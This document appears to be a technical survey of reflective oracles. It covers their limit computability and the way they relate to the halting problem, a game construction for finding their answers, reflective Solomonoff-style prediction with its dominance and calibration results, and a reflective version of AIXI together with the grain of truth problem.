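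The 2016 proof turns an existence result for reflective oracles into a program that approximates one. We can stop the program at any time and read off its current answer to a question. But we can't know whether it will later abandon its current path, because a path may fail only when some machine produces an output after running for a very long time.

Leike also describes the construction as a new proof that reflective oracles exist, but as written it depends on the 2015 proof. The infinite path comes from rounding an oracle whose existence that proof established.

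### Why an answer of 1 does not prove halting

Let H be a machine that runs some ordinary program and outputs 1 if the program halts. If the program halts, H outputs 1 with probability 1, so a reflective oracle must answer 1 to O(H, p) for every threshold p below 1. If the program never halts, the oracle can give either answer, so an answer of 1 doesn't prove that the program halts. An answer of 0 to O(H, 1/2) would prove that the program never halts, but the oracle never has to give that answer.

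Corollary 7 of Leike and colleagues shows that no machine can decide halting whichever reflective oracle it is given. The proof uses the fact that some reflective oracle is limit computable.

1. Suppose that there is a machine T that takes any program as its input. With every reflective oracle, T outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2 if the program halts, and 0 with probability greater than 1/2 if it doesn't.
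2. Let O be the limit computable oracle. Ask O whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2 on a given program. By the two rules, O always answers 1 if the program halts and always answers 0 if it doesn't. T itself may sometimes be wrong, but these answers never are.
3. A machine that can decide halting can also compute O's probabilities to any precision. It takes the current guess and asks whether any later guess will differ from it by more than, say, 0.01. This is a halting question about the program that searches for such a guess. If the answer is yes, the machine moves on to the next guess and asks again. The guesses converge, so eventually the answer is no, and the current guess is then accurate to within 0.01.
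4. Let T′ be a machine that computes in this way the probability that O answers 1 to O(T′, 1/2), to within 1/3. It outputs 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise.
5. T′ always halts, and it always gives the same output because the answers in step 2 are never random. It therefore leads to the same contradiction as the variant of the liar machine that computed its own answer.

The corollary as printed is slightly too strong. For programs that never halt, it only requires T to output 1 with probability less than 1/2. The machine H already meets this condition, because it outputs 1 with probability 1 if the program halts and with probability 0 if it doesn't. Step 2 needs the stronger condition that T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1/2, since otherwise O could answer 1.

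### Some reflective oracles do encode halting

The words "every reflective oracle" in the corollary matter because some reflective oracles do decide halting for ordinary programs. Each ordinary program has a machine H, and we can choose the filled-in value q = 0 for H if the program never halts. These machines make no oracle calls, so this choice obeys the rules however the oracle answers other questions. Fallenstein and colleagues' result on answers fixed in advance then guarantees a reflective oracle with these values. With that oracle, O(H, 1/2) returns 1 if the program halts and 0 if it doesn't.

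This oracle decides halting for ordinary programs, but not for all machines that use it. To use it this way, a machine would have to know that it had this oracle and not another one. If the filled-in values were 1 instead, the same question would get the answer 1 whether or not the program halted.

Steps 2 to 5 of the corollary's proof work for any limit computable reflective oracle, so no such oracle lets a machine decide halting. The oracle we described above therefore can't be limit computable. We can approximate its answers about the machines H by guessing 0 until the program halts, so some of its other answers must be impossible to approximate.

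No general method can decide halting from a reflective oracle's answers, because the rules don't determine the answer about a machine that never halts. Leike and colleagues say that randomness makes halting undecidable by removing enough information from the answers. Randomness is not the whole explanation, since the oracle that encodes halting also has to answer at random about the liar machine.

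Wyeth and colleagues give another reason why some reflective oracles are not limit computable. As we saw, any probability distribution over infinite strings can be built into some reflective oracle, and most distributions are not limit computable. If an ordinary program can compute a distribution, a machine can generate it with every reflective oracle. They leave open whether this is true of any other distributions.

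### One threshold or a range

Leike and colleagues define a reflective oracle by the two rules alone. Wyeth and colleagues also require a single filled-in value q, like the one in the 2015 existence proof, and call such an oracle a *step* reflective oracle.

The difference shows when a machine tries to find q by binary search. For a machine L that loops forever, a step oracle might have q = 0.3, and every search would then converge to 0.3. Under the looser definition, an oracle could answer 1 with probability 1/2 at every threshold. Each step of the search would then go up or down at random, and the result could be any number from 0 to 1. One search might give 0.12 and the next 0.87.

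Leike and colleagues deal with this by using the average result of the search as the probability of output 1. For L, the average is 1/2. In general, each result lies between a and 1 − b, so the average does too and is an acceptable filled-in value.

Wyeth and colleagues show how a machine can use this average. Let C be a machine that searches for M's threshold and outputs 1 with probability equal to the result. C is certain to halt, and over all possible searches it outputs 1 with probability equal to the average. Even a looser oracle must therefore answer 1 to questions about C at probabilities below the average and 0 at probabilities above it. For machines with two outputs, one can turn any looser oracle into a step oracle by asking about C instead of M. The calls that M itself makes need the same replacement.

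The looser definition makes the search for a limit computable oracle a little simpler, because the program only has to check the two rules, but this definition does not extend easily to machines with more outputs.

### Larger alphabets

Suppose machines can output red, green or blue, and the oracle takes questions of the form "does M output colour c with probability greater than p?". For the looping machine L, the rules don't restrict any of the answers. If we only applied the looser rules to each colour separately, the oracle could answer as if L output red with probability 0.9, green with 0.8 and blue with 0.7. These add up to 2.4, so they are not a probability distribution.

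With two outputs, this problem doesn't arise, because the probability of 0 is whatever remains after the probability of 1. With three or more, the definition has to require the filled-in values to add up to 1. Theorem 43 of Wyeth and colleagues states that for any finite set of outputs, there is a limit computable oracle that meets this condition.

Their proof uses the same search with additional tests. For each machine and output, the answers must never increase as the threshold rises, and at most one threshold can have a random answer. To keep the total probability at 1, the program also compares the highest threshold whose answer is 1 and the lowest threshold whose answer is 0 for each output. If an output has no such threshold yet, the program uses 0 for the highest or 1 for the lowest.

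| Output of L | Highest threshold with answer 1 | Lowest threshold with answer 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Green | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Blue | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The filled-in value for each colour must lie between the two numbers in its row. The partial oracle passes if the middle column totals at most 1 and the last column totals at least 1, as they do here. For instance, values of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 would fit. If the highest thresholds with answer 1 were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, they would total 1.2, and no probability distribution could fit the answers.

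As the program considers more questions, it adds thresholds between the numbers in each row, and the gaps shrink to zero. Both totals then converge to the same number, which must be 1.

A random answer determines q for one output immediately. The changes allowed after level k add up to less than 1/2^k at every later level, and can reach 1/2^k only in the limit. A probability strictly between 0 and 1 at level k is at least 1/2^k away from both, so it is still random at every later level. Only one threshold can have a random answer, so that threshold must be q.

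### A game whose players find the answers

If a set of questions is small enough and its machines always halt, one can find the oracle's answers without an endless search. Theorem 5.1 of Fallenstein and colleagues turns such a set into an ordinary game, and any Nash equilibrium of the game gives the answers.

The set must be finite. It must also be closed, meaning that its machines make only queries that are in the set. Finally, there must be a number B such that no machine makes more than B calls in a run. The last two conditions must hold however the oracle answers. They exclude the machine that repeats a query until it gets a 0, because it could make any number of calls.

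For a set of n questions, the game has n(2B + 1) players, each choosing 0 or 1. Each question has one main player, B copy players, and B auxiliary players. The main player's probability of choosing 1 will be the oracle's probability of answering 1 to that question.

The smallest interesting case is the set that contains only O(M, 1/2), where M is the liar machine. M makes one call, so B = 1 and there are three players.

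| Player | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Main | 1/2 for choosing 0. For choosing 1, it gets 1 if the copy chooses 0, and otherwise nothing. |
| Copy | 1 if it makes the same choice as the auxiliary player, and otherwise nothing. |
| Auxiliary | 1 if it makes the same choice as the main player and the copy doesn't, and otherwise nothing. |

Let s be the probability that the main player chooses 1, and c the probability that the copy does. The auxiliary player's expected utility is c(1 − s) if it chooses 0 and s(1 − c) if it chooses 1.

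- If c is greater than s, the auxiliary player prefers 0. The copy then also prefers 0, which makes c equal to 0, and c can't be greater than s.
- If c is less than s, the auxiliary player prefers 1. The copy then also prefers 1, which makes c equal to 1, and c can't be less than s.

So c equals s in equilibrium. The copy chooses with the same probability as the main player but independently, like a separate call to the oracle on the same question.

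The main player's expected payoff from choosing 1 is 1 − c, which equals 1 − s in equilibrium. This is also the probability that M outputs 1 if the oracle answers 1 with probability s. Choosing 0 pays 1/2, so the main player prefers 1 if M outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2 and prefers 0 if that probability is less than 1/2, which are the rules for a reflective oracle. The only equilibrium is s = 1/2, as we found earlier for the liar machine.

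The main player needs a copy because it can't use its own choice to represent M's call. If it did, then whenever it considered choosing 1, it would have to assume that the call also returned 1, although the two should be independent.

A machine that makes more calls needs more copies. Let N call O(M, 1/2) twice and output 1 only if both answers are 1. The set that contains O(M, 1/2) and O(N, 1/3) has n = 2 and B = 2, so its game has ten players. The main player for N gets 1/3 for choosing 0. For choosing 1, it gets 1 if both copies of M's main player choose 1, which happens with probability 1/4. Its expected payoff for choosing 1 is therefore 1/4, which is less than 1/3, so it chooses 0 and the oracle answers 0 to O(N, 1/3).

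The general construction works the same way. Since each machine makes a limited number of calls, its probability of outputting 1 is a polynomial in the oracle's probabilities, such as 1 − x for M and x² for N. A main player's payoff for choosing 1 equals this polynomial on average, with a separate copy for each factor of x. Any method of finding Nash equilibria then finds the oracle's answers on the set.

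These games can also replace the 2015 existence proof in the construction of a limit computable oracle that obeys the two rules. For any k, we take the machines in the first k questions, stop each one after k steps or when it asks a later question, and count a stopped run as an output of 0. The corresponding game has an equilibrium, and we round its probabilities to get a path of partial oracles that passes the test at every level up to k. Since there is such a path for every k and each partial oracle has finitely many extensions, there is an infinite path.

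### Oracles with a time limit

One could try to make the oracle computable by requiring correct answers only about machines that halt within a time limit. Each question would come with a number n, and the oracle would have to be right about a machine only if that machine halts within a limit that depends on n, such as 100n² steps.

Such an oracle still has to answer questions about computations with no time limit. Let A be any program that outputs 0 or 1 if it halts. The machine E(n) simulates A for n steps. If A halts in that time, E(n) outputs A's output. Otherwise, E(n) asks the oracle whether E(2n) outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and outputs the answer. Simulating n steps of A takes roughly n log n steps, so each E(n) can finish within its time limit.

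Suppose A halts after 1,000 steps and outputs 1. Then E(1,024) outputs 1, so E(512) gets the answer 1 and outputs it, as do E(256), E(128) and so on down to E(1). A question about E(1), which runs for only a few steps, therefore reveals the result of the whole computation.

If A never halts, the chain of questions never ends. The oracle can then answer 1 to all of them or 0 to all of them, just as it can for a single machine that loops forever, even though every machine in the chain halts quickly. The answers about E(1) also extend any partial function with values 0 and 1, so no program can compute them, by the argument from the start of this section.

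To keep the limit from growing, we use the same n, and so the same limit f(n) on running time and question length, for every machine that another machine asks about. Only finitely many questions fit within this limit, so the set of questions for each n is finite. If we stop any machine that exceeds the limit and count this as an output of 0, every machine these questions are about halts, asks only questions from the set and makes at most f(n) calls. Theorem 5.1 then applies, and a program can find the oracle by solving a game.

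An oracle with a time limit can still give the result of a computation that takes far longer than f(n), as long as the computation doesn't need too much memory. Each machine in a chain carries out one step, then queries the oracle about the output of a machine that starts from the new memory contents. The queries stay about the same length however long the computation runs. If the computation halts, the last machine outputs the result, and the oracle's answers pass it back to the first machine. A step counter in the memory can prevent the computation from looping.

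The oracle can also tell whether at least one string of m bits passes a test, without trying them one by one. A machine can choose m bits by flipping coins and output 1 if they pass. If any string passes, the machine outputs 1 with probability at least 1/2^m. If none does, the probability is 0. Asking the oracle whether the probability is above 1/2^(m+1) separates the two cases. For m = 3, a single passing string gives a probability of 1/8, so the threshold is 1/16. A threshold of 0 would not work, because the oracle could answer at random if no string passes.

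The limit makes the oracle computable in principle, but the computation can still be very large. If questions can be up to 100 bits long, there are about 2^101 of them, and the game needs a main player for each one.

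## Predicting a sequence when some hypotheses stop producing output

Suppose a source produces an endless sequence of bits, and before each bit we have to state the probability that it will be 1. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the early 1960s, treats every program as a hypothesis about the source. Some programs stop producing bits, and the method has no way to remove them. A reflective oracle fills in the missing bits, so these programs don't need to be removed.

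### Weights that fall with length

A program of k bits gets the weight 2^−k. Programs are encoded so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. Let S(x) be the probability that a program chosen with these weights has output that begins with the string x. After we see x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is S(x1)/S(x).

Imagine that there are only three programs and that the sequence so far is 111.

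| Program | Weight | Chance of 111 | Chance of 1111 | Chance of 1110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prints 1 forever | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prints 111, then loops | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flips a fair coin for each bit | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Weighted total S | | 0.5625 | 0.28125 | 0.03125 |

The last two totals add up to 0.3125, which is 0.25 less than S(111). This shortfall is the weight of the program that stops after 111, and it makes S a semimeasure. After 111, S gives a probability of 0.28125/0.5625 = 0.5 to a 1 and about 0.06 to a 0. The remaining 0.44 is the probability that the sequence ends. Solomonoff also introduced a normalised version, which divides by S(x0) + S(x1) instead of S(x) and here gives 0.9 for a 1 and 0.1 for a 0. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane note in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) that most researchers have kept the unnormalised version for technical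 convenience, because the difference seldom matters.

The method is appealing because its forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1 whenever a computable probability distribution generates the sequence. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) explains that this includes any fixed computable sequence, which corresponds to a distribution that gives all its probability to that sequence.

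### Why the loops have to stay in

Using only programs that produce bits forever would be simpler, but no program can identify them all. A further difficulty is that no computable predictor can dominate every computable hypothesis. Suppose P did. Let D be a program that computes P's probability that the next bit is 1 to within 0.1, then outputs 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. P then gives each of D's bits a probability of at most 0.6, so it gives the first n bits a probability of at most 0.6^n, which is less than one in a million by the 28th bit. D gives its own sequence probability 1, so P's probability eventually falls below any fixed positive fraction of D's, which means P does not dominate D.

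Solomonoff's S avoids this because no program can compute it. A program can approach S(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding the weight of each one whose output begins with x. This total only rises, but the forecast S(x1)/S(x) can move in both directions because it is a ratio of two such totals. In the example, suppose we discover the output of the coin-flipping program first, then that of the program that prints 1 forever, and finally that of the program that loops.

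| Programs found so far | Estimate of S(111) | Estimate of S(1111) | Forecast of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 0.0625 | 0.03125 | 0.5 |
| Also 1 forever | 0.3125 | 0.28125 | 0.9 |
| Also 111, then a loop | 0.5625 | 0.28125 | 0.5 |

Theorem 6 of *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) shows that no program can approach all of these forecasts from below. They are limit computable, but *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) notes that this does not guarantee that the approximation gets closer at each step. Leike places the normalised forecasts at the same level of computability, so normalising does not make prediction any harder.

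An ordinary oracle doesn't help. If we give the programs a halting oracle, they can compute the old forecasts. But the hypotheses can then use the oracle too, and no machine with that oracle can compute the forecasts of a predictor for this larger class. Kusum points out that this happens with every deterministic oracle. It happens because the program D can consult whatever oracle P uses. The predictor is always more powerful than the hypotheses it considers, so a hypothesis that uses the predictor's forecasts falls outside the class.

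### Completing every hypothesis

With a reflective oracle O, a hypothesis can again be a machine that takes the earlier bits as input and outputs the next one. The oracle completes the machine's output on every input, so no probability is lost from one bit to the next, and the result is a proper probability distribution over infinite sequences.

We can now list the whole class by listing all the machines, without checking which ones halt. The list includes every distribution that a machine with O can generate, because completion doesn't change the distribution of a machine that always halts. It includes no others, because a machine with O can generate any completion by binary search.

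The class depends partly on the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues note that two machines with identical output probabilities may have different completions, because the oracle can fill in different values for their loops.

Like the simplicity prior that Benya_Fallenstein defined in January 2015, a predictor for this class should be a mixture of all the hypotheses, with more weight on those with shorter descriptions. The natural weight for a hypothesis whose shortest description has k bits is 2^−k, but this is hard to use because no program can compute k, so we can only approach the weights from below. The weights also add up to less than 1. Let mix(x) be the weighted total of the probabilities that the completions give to x. A machine with O can approach mix(x) from below, but a forecast is again a ratio of two such numbers.

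Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a machine G that refers to its own completion. Let R(x) be the probability that G's completion assigns to x. Given x, G outputs the bit b with probability mix(xb)/R(x), and otherwise runs forever. G can approximate mix(xb) from below, and it can compute R(x) to any precision by querying the oracle about itself.

Suppose mix(x) = 0.4, mix(x1) = 0.3, mix(x0) = 0.1 and R(x) = 0.5. G then outputs 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.2, and fails to halt with probability 0.2. If the oracle completes the probability of 1 to 0.7, then R(x1) is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and R(x0) is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Both are at least as large as the corresponding values of mix. This holds for any completion the rules allow, since completion can only add to the probability of an output. By induction, R(x) is at least mix(x) for every string x.

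R therefore belongs to the class and dominates every member of it. It also dominates Solomonoff's S, because replacing mix(xb) with S(xb) in the construction gives a member of the class that is at least as large as S everywhere.

This advantage is relative to the oracle and does not make the forecasts easy to obtain. If O is limit computable, R's forecasts are limit computable, as Solomonoff's are. Unlike with Solomonoff's predictor, however, a hypothesis can use the predictor's forecasts and still belong to the class.

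### What a 20-bit hypothesis can gain

Forecasters often measure errors by log loss. A forecast that gave probability p to the bit that occurred has a log loss of log₂(1/p) bits, so a forecast of 1/2 has a loss of one bit and a forecast of 1 has a loss of zero. The probabilities given to the successive bits of a string x multiply to R(x), so their log losses add up to log₂(1/R(x)).

A hypothesis H with a 20-bit description has weight 2^−20, or about one in a million, so R(x) is at least H(x)/2^20 for every string x. Taking logarithms shows that the total log loss of R can exceed that of H by at most 20 bits. This limit holds for every sequence, regardless of its length or what produced it.

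If H always gives the correct bit probability 1, this limits how often R can be unsure.

| Probability R gives to the correct bit | Extra loss each time | Most times this can happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.152 bits | 131 |
| 0.99 | 0.0145 bits | 1,379 |

For other hypotheses, the limit applies to the running total. H may do worse than R for a while and then gain more than 20 bits on R, but its overall lead never exceeds 20 bits.

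The program D, which defeated every computable predictor, has a counterpart here that queries the oracle about whether R gives the next bit a probability above 1/2 of being 1, and outputs the opposite of the answer. This machine always halts, so it belongs to the class. Suppose its description has 20 bits. Whenever R's forecast differs from 1/2, the machine is certain to output the bit to which R gave the lower probability, so R loses more than one bit. When the forecast is exactly 1/2, the machine's own probabilities predict the bit at least as well as R's on average. R therefore makes fewer than 20 forecasts other than 1/2, on average, over the entire infinite sequence.

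### A pattern in every second bit

In many problems, only part of the sequence follows a rule. Lattimore and colleagues consider sequences such as 00 11 00 00 11, in which every even bit repeats the bit before it and the odd bits can be anything. The rule for the even bits is easy to learn. But if the odd bits follow no computable distribution, neither does the whole sequence, so the theorem about computable sources does not apply.

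The same problem arises when a program learns to label examples. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) describes a classifier that separates black-and-white films from colour films. The labelling rule may be simple, but a probability distribution over films would be extremely complicated, and it isn't clear what a realistic one would be.

Lattimore and colleagues proved that the unnormalised S can fail on the repeated bits. There are sequences that follow the rule throughout, but on which S's probability for the correct even bit does not converge to 1. The failure comes from programs that stop. To see how, choose a number n and build a string z as follows:

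1. Start with the empty string and approach the values of S from below.
2. If the estimate of S(z0) or S(z1) rises above 2^−n, extend z with the other bit.
3. Repeat step 2 for as long as this keeps happening.

Each extension loses more than 2^−n of probability, so there are fewer than 2^n extensions. After the last one, S(z0) and S(z1) are each at most 2^−n. But a short program can write z by following these steps, since they depend only on n. Describing n takes about 2 log₂ n bits, or about 20 bits for n = 1,000. In that case, S(z) is at least about 2^−20, up to a constant factor, while S(z0) + S(z1) is at most 2^−999. Almost all the weight on z belongs to programs that write nothing after it, including the program that built z, which waits forever for another estimate to rise.

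Lattimore and colleagues then joined infinitely many such strings together and doubled every bit. The resulting sequence obeys the rule, but S keeps giving a substantial probability that the sequence will end. They state that their results hold for every choice of universal machine. Bauwens and Kuznetsov, who allow a wider range of versions of S, think the failure occurs for some versions but not all.

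The normalised version does learn the repeated bits, along with every other pattern given by a computable rule that always halts, either predicting the next bit or declining to. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the theorem fails for rules that may run forever instead of declining, but they left this open. Their proof converts every program that breaks the pattern into one that halts at the first violation, and shows that such programs have negligible weight compared with S. That last step relies on a theorem known only from a private communication, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov could find no public version of it.

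### Clamping the forecast

In a fellowship project mentored by Cole Wyeth and Aram Ebtekar, Kusum used a much more direct argument to show that the reflective predictor R learns partial patterns. A partial model here consists of two computable functions of all the earlier bits, which give a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the probability that the next bit is 1. For the repeated bits, both limits equal the previous bit at even positions. At odd positions, l is 0 and u is 1, so the model doesn't restrict the probability.

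The proof compares R with a hypothesis that uses R's forecast if it lies in the permitted interval from l to u, and otherwise uses the nearer endpoint. If the interval is from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, a forecast of 0.2 becomes 0.4, a forecast of 0.5 stays the same, and a forecast of 0.9 becomes 0.7.

A machine with O can compute R's forecasts, so the clamped hypothesis belongs to the class that R dominates. Its description needs only the bits that specify l and u, plus a fixed number for the clamping procedure. This step can fail in ordinary Solomonoff induction, where a hypothesis that uses S's forecasts might not belong to the class that S dominates.

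If the true probability lies in the permitted interval, clamping reduces the expected log loss. The next table shows an example in which the permitted interval is 0.4 to 0.7, so clamping lowers a forecast of 0.9 to 0.7.

| True probability of 1 | Expected loss with 0.9 | Expected loss with 0.7 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.05 bits | 1.25 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 0.6 | 1.42 bits | 1.00 bits | 0.42 bits |
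| 0.7 | 1.10 bits | 0.88 bits | 0.22 bits |

The saving is smallest, but still positive, when the true probability is at the end of the interval nearest to the forecast. Since dominance limits the total saving, R cannot keep making forecasts far outside the interval.

Let d be the distance from R's forecast to the permitted interval at a given step, and let k be the length of the shortest description of l and u plus a constant that depends only on R. By Theorem 2.6, the expected sum of d² over the whole sequence is at most (k ln 2)/2. If k is 20, the bound is 6.93, so on average R's forecast is more than 0.1 outside the interval at most 693 times. With probability 1, d converges to zero. The theorem holds for every source that respects the limits, including uncomputable sources and sources whose unrestricted bits depend on R's forecasts.

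Kusum extends the theorem to statements about several future bits, such as "at least one of the next three bits will be 1". This multiplies the bound by roughly the number of bits.

### How fast each predictor learns selected bits

For a rule that fixes certain bits, the two limits are equal wherever the rule makes a prediction. It follows immediately that R's probability for the correct bit converges to 1 along those positions, which is Kusum's Corollary 2.7. Corollary 2.8 covers rules that give probabilities instead of definite bits, such as a rule that makes a label 1 with probability 0.7 after one kind of input and 0.2 after another. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether the normalised S learns such patterns. Kusum answers the question for R and says that it remains open for S.

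Rules that fix bits exactly also allow a comparison of speed. The clamped hypothesis gives the correct bit probability 1 at the selected positions and agrees with R everywhere else, so its whole advantage over R comes from those positions. If R gives the correct bit probability p, its error 1 − p is at most ln(1/p). The errors at the selected positions therefore total at most k ln 2, which is 13.9 for k = 20.

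Lattimore and colleagues had suggested that a bound of this kind, proportional to the length of the rule, might hold for the normalised S. Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved in October 2026 that it does not, because for some computable patterns the sum of the errors has no upper limit, although it can grow very slowly. They found a limit for the sum of the squared errors, but it grows roughly as 2^(2k), which is about a trillion for k = 20. They proved that this limit can be reduced to a polynomial in k for classifiers that run within a fixed time limit, but they don't know whether it can be in general.

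A linear bound is also possible without any oracle. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also consider predictors that take the inputs as given and assign probabilities only to the labels. For these, the errors add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant. But this method requires specifying in advance which bits are inputs and which are labels. R doesn't need this information, because the theorem applies to every computable choice of positions at once.

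### Calibration on every sequence

A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events it gives a probability of 0.7 actually happen. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a Bayesian predictor is almost certain to be calibrated if its probabilities are correct. Kusum proves a form of calibration for R that holds on every sequence, including those to which R gives probability zero.

The proof again compares R with a hypothesis that adjusts R's forecasts. Suppose that when R forecasts 0.7, the next bit is 1 in 80% of cases. A hypothesis could copy R's other forecasts and raise this one to 0.721. When the bit is 1, the hypothesis gains log₂ 1.03, or about 0.043 bits. When the bit is 0, it loses about 0.105 bits. The average gain is 0.8 × 0.043 − 0.2 × 0.105, or about 0.013 bits. If the hypothesis has a 20-bit description, its lead would pass 20 bits after about 1,520 such forecasts.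 Dominance rules out a lead that large, so the error cannot persist.

To test the forecasts between two values a and b, Kusum gives each forecast a weight from 0 to 1. The weight falls gradually to zero at a and b, because a machine that can only approximate a forecast can't always tell which side of a sharp boundary the forecast is on. If the total weight grows without limit, the weighted proportion of 1s eventually gets as close as we like to the range from a to b.

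This constrains R even on a sequence designed to defeat it. Suppose the next bit is always 1 if R's forecast is at most 1/2, and always 0 otherwise. If R made infinitely many forecasts between 0.3 and 0.4, a 1 would follow every one of them, so the proportion of 1s would be 1, well outside that range. R can therefore make only finitely many such forecasts, and the same is true of any range strictly between 0 and 1/2 or strictly between 1/2 and 1.

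### Recovering every hypothesis from one predictor

Anything a machine can compute from R's forecasts belongs to the reflective class. Kusum also asks whether, conversely, a machine could compute every hypothesis in the class from R's forecasts alone, without the oracle.

Dominance does not guarantee this. An infinite sequence can begin with at most one of the strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on, so changing the forecast right after each string affects any sequence at most once. Starting from any predictor that gives every string a positive probability, Kusum hides an uncomputable sequence of bits by adjusting the forecast after the nth string up or down according to the nth bit. The new predictor gives every string between half and twice its old probability, so each predictor dominates the other. But no program can compute the new forecasts from the old ones, because comparing the two would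 reveal the hidden bits.

The proof of Theorem 3.2 uses the same strings to store the hypotheses. There are countably many pairs of a hypothesis and a history of earlier bits, so we can assign each pair its own string. If the hypothesis assigns probability p to the next bit being 1 after that history, the new predictor's forecast after the assigned string is 1/3 + p/3. For example, p = 0.9 becomes a forecast of about 0.633. A machine can recover p by multiplying the forecast by 3 and subtracting 1.

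These forecasts always lie between 1/3 and 2/3, so storing the information lowers the probability assigned to any sequence by at most a factor of 3, which adds at most about 1.6 bits of log loss in total. The new predictor therefore still dominates the class. It also belongs to the class, because a machine with O can find all the stored values. Every hypothesis can be computed from the new predictor's forecasts, although the forecasts needed may be for strings that never occur in the sequence being predicted.

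Kusum does not resolve whether the original predictor R already has this property. It is also unknown whether any dominant predictor in the reflective class lacks it, because the predictor with the hidden bits may be outside the class.

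## Learning agents that model agents like themselves

Unlike the predictors in the previous section, which only observe a sequence, an agent also acts. What it sees next can depend on its actions and on what other agents expect it to do. A reflective oracle lets a learning agent include agents of its own kind among its hypotheses.

### AIXI

AIXI, the ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, combines Solomonoff induction with planning. In each round of interaction with its environment, it chooses an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Each of its hypotheses about the environment is a program that takes the history of actions and percepts, including the latest action, and outputs the next percept. As in Solomonoff induction, shorter programs get more weight.

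AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected total of future rewards, assuming that it will also choose the best action in every later round. Later rewards count for less, which keeps the total finite. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward counts 0.9 times as much as the same reward one round earlier. We scale the totals so that a reward of 1 in every round has a total of 1.

Suppose an agent has a red button that always gives a reward of 0.6 and a blue button that gives either 1 every time or 0 every time. The agent thinks the two cases are equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.9 and values normalized so that a reward of 1 every round is worth 1, pressing blue once and then keeping to the better button is worth 1 in the good case and 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 in the bad case, or 0.77 on average. Pressing red forever is worth only 0.6. AIXI takes into account what it will learn, so it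 tries blue even though its expected reward in that round is only 0.5.

AIXI is not among its own hypotheses, because those are ordinary programs and no ordinary program can do what AIXI does. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that AIXI is not even limit computable. They also found a limit computable agent whose expected reward is within any chosen ε of the best possible, but limit computability only requires a program's guesses to converge, which is not enough to make the agent one of AIXI's hypotheses.

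An environment that contains AIXI is therefore outside the class of environments that AIXI considers, so the usual guarantee that a Bayesian agent learns to predict its environment doesn't apply. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* gives a game between two AIXIs as an example. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove that the failures people commonly attribute to AIXI as a part of its own world really occur.

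### A reflective AIXI

*Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) replaces AIXI's hypotheses with probabilistic oracle machines that share a reflective oracle. The agent is also such a machine, so its hypotheses can include environments that contain it.

The oracle completes each hypothesis, as it did in sequence prediction, so every machine gives a proper distribution over percepts. The agent can find these probabilities by binary search.

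The agent must then combine the hypotheses and update their weights. Wyeth and colleagues report that the 2015 paper did this by rejection sampling. A machine picks a hypothesis at random according to the prior and uses it to generate percepts for the actions taken so far. If these match the real history, the machine outputs the hypothesis's next percept. Otherwise it picks again. A hypothesis that gives the history twice as much probability passes this test twice as often, so the outputs have the right probabilities.

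Rejection sampling needs weights that a machine can draw from, and a machine can't draw from the usual simplicity weights. To handle these weights, Leike and colleagues used a mixture that refers to its own completion, like the dominant predictor in the previous section. The mixture needs its completed probabilities only for earlier percepts, so the definition isn't circular. The completed mixture again belongs to the class and dominates every environment in it.

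The agent also has to compare plans over an infinite future, and it can estimate their values by looking a limited number of rounds ahead. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the next 44 rounds has less than 1% of the total weight, so ignoring it changes a value by less than 0.01. The agent can bound the values from both above and below only because the percept probabilities sum to one. If some probability were missing, the agent could approximate the probabilities only from below and would never know how close it was.

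The agent can't settle a comparison between two equally good actions by estimating their values, however precisely. It therefore asks the oracle about a machine that compares the long-run values of its two actions, like the comparison machine in one-shot games. The 2015 paper stated without proof that the resulting strategy is optimal, and Leike and colleagues later proved it. A deterministic optimal strategy also always exists, but typically no machine with the oracle can carry it out.

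### The grain of truth problem

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players can learn to play close to a Nash equilibrium in a game they repeat forever. The players know their own payoffs and see one another's actions. Each must play a best reply to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs must contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

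The condition on beliefs is hard to meet because each player's strategy is a best reply to its beliefs about the other players' strategies. If each player's prior covers a class of strategies, the best replies to these priors must also be in the class. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class that meets this requirement.

A class that contains only the strategies of one equilibrium includes each player's best reply to the others, but leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all strategies contains every best reply, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give every strategy positive probability.

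Kalai and Lehrer's own example uses the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in their class cooperates either forever or until some round t, after which it defects forever. If the other player defects earlier, the strategy switches to permanent defection. With our earlier payoffs, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the other player will defect from round 10 onwards, a player with a discount factor of 0.9 does best to defect from round 9, because that brings 3 instead of 2 in round 9 and doesn't lower any later payoff. This best reply is again in the class.

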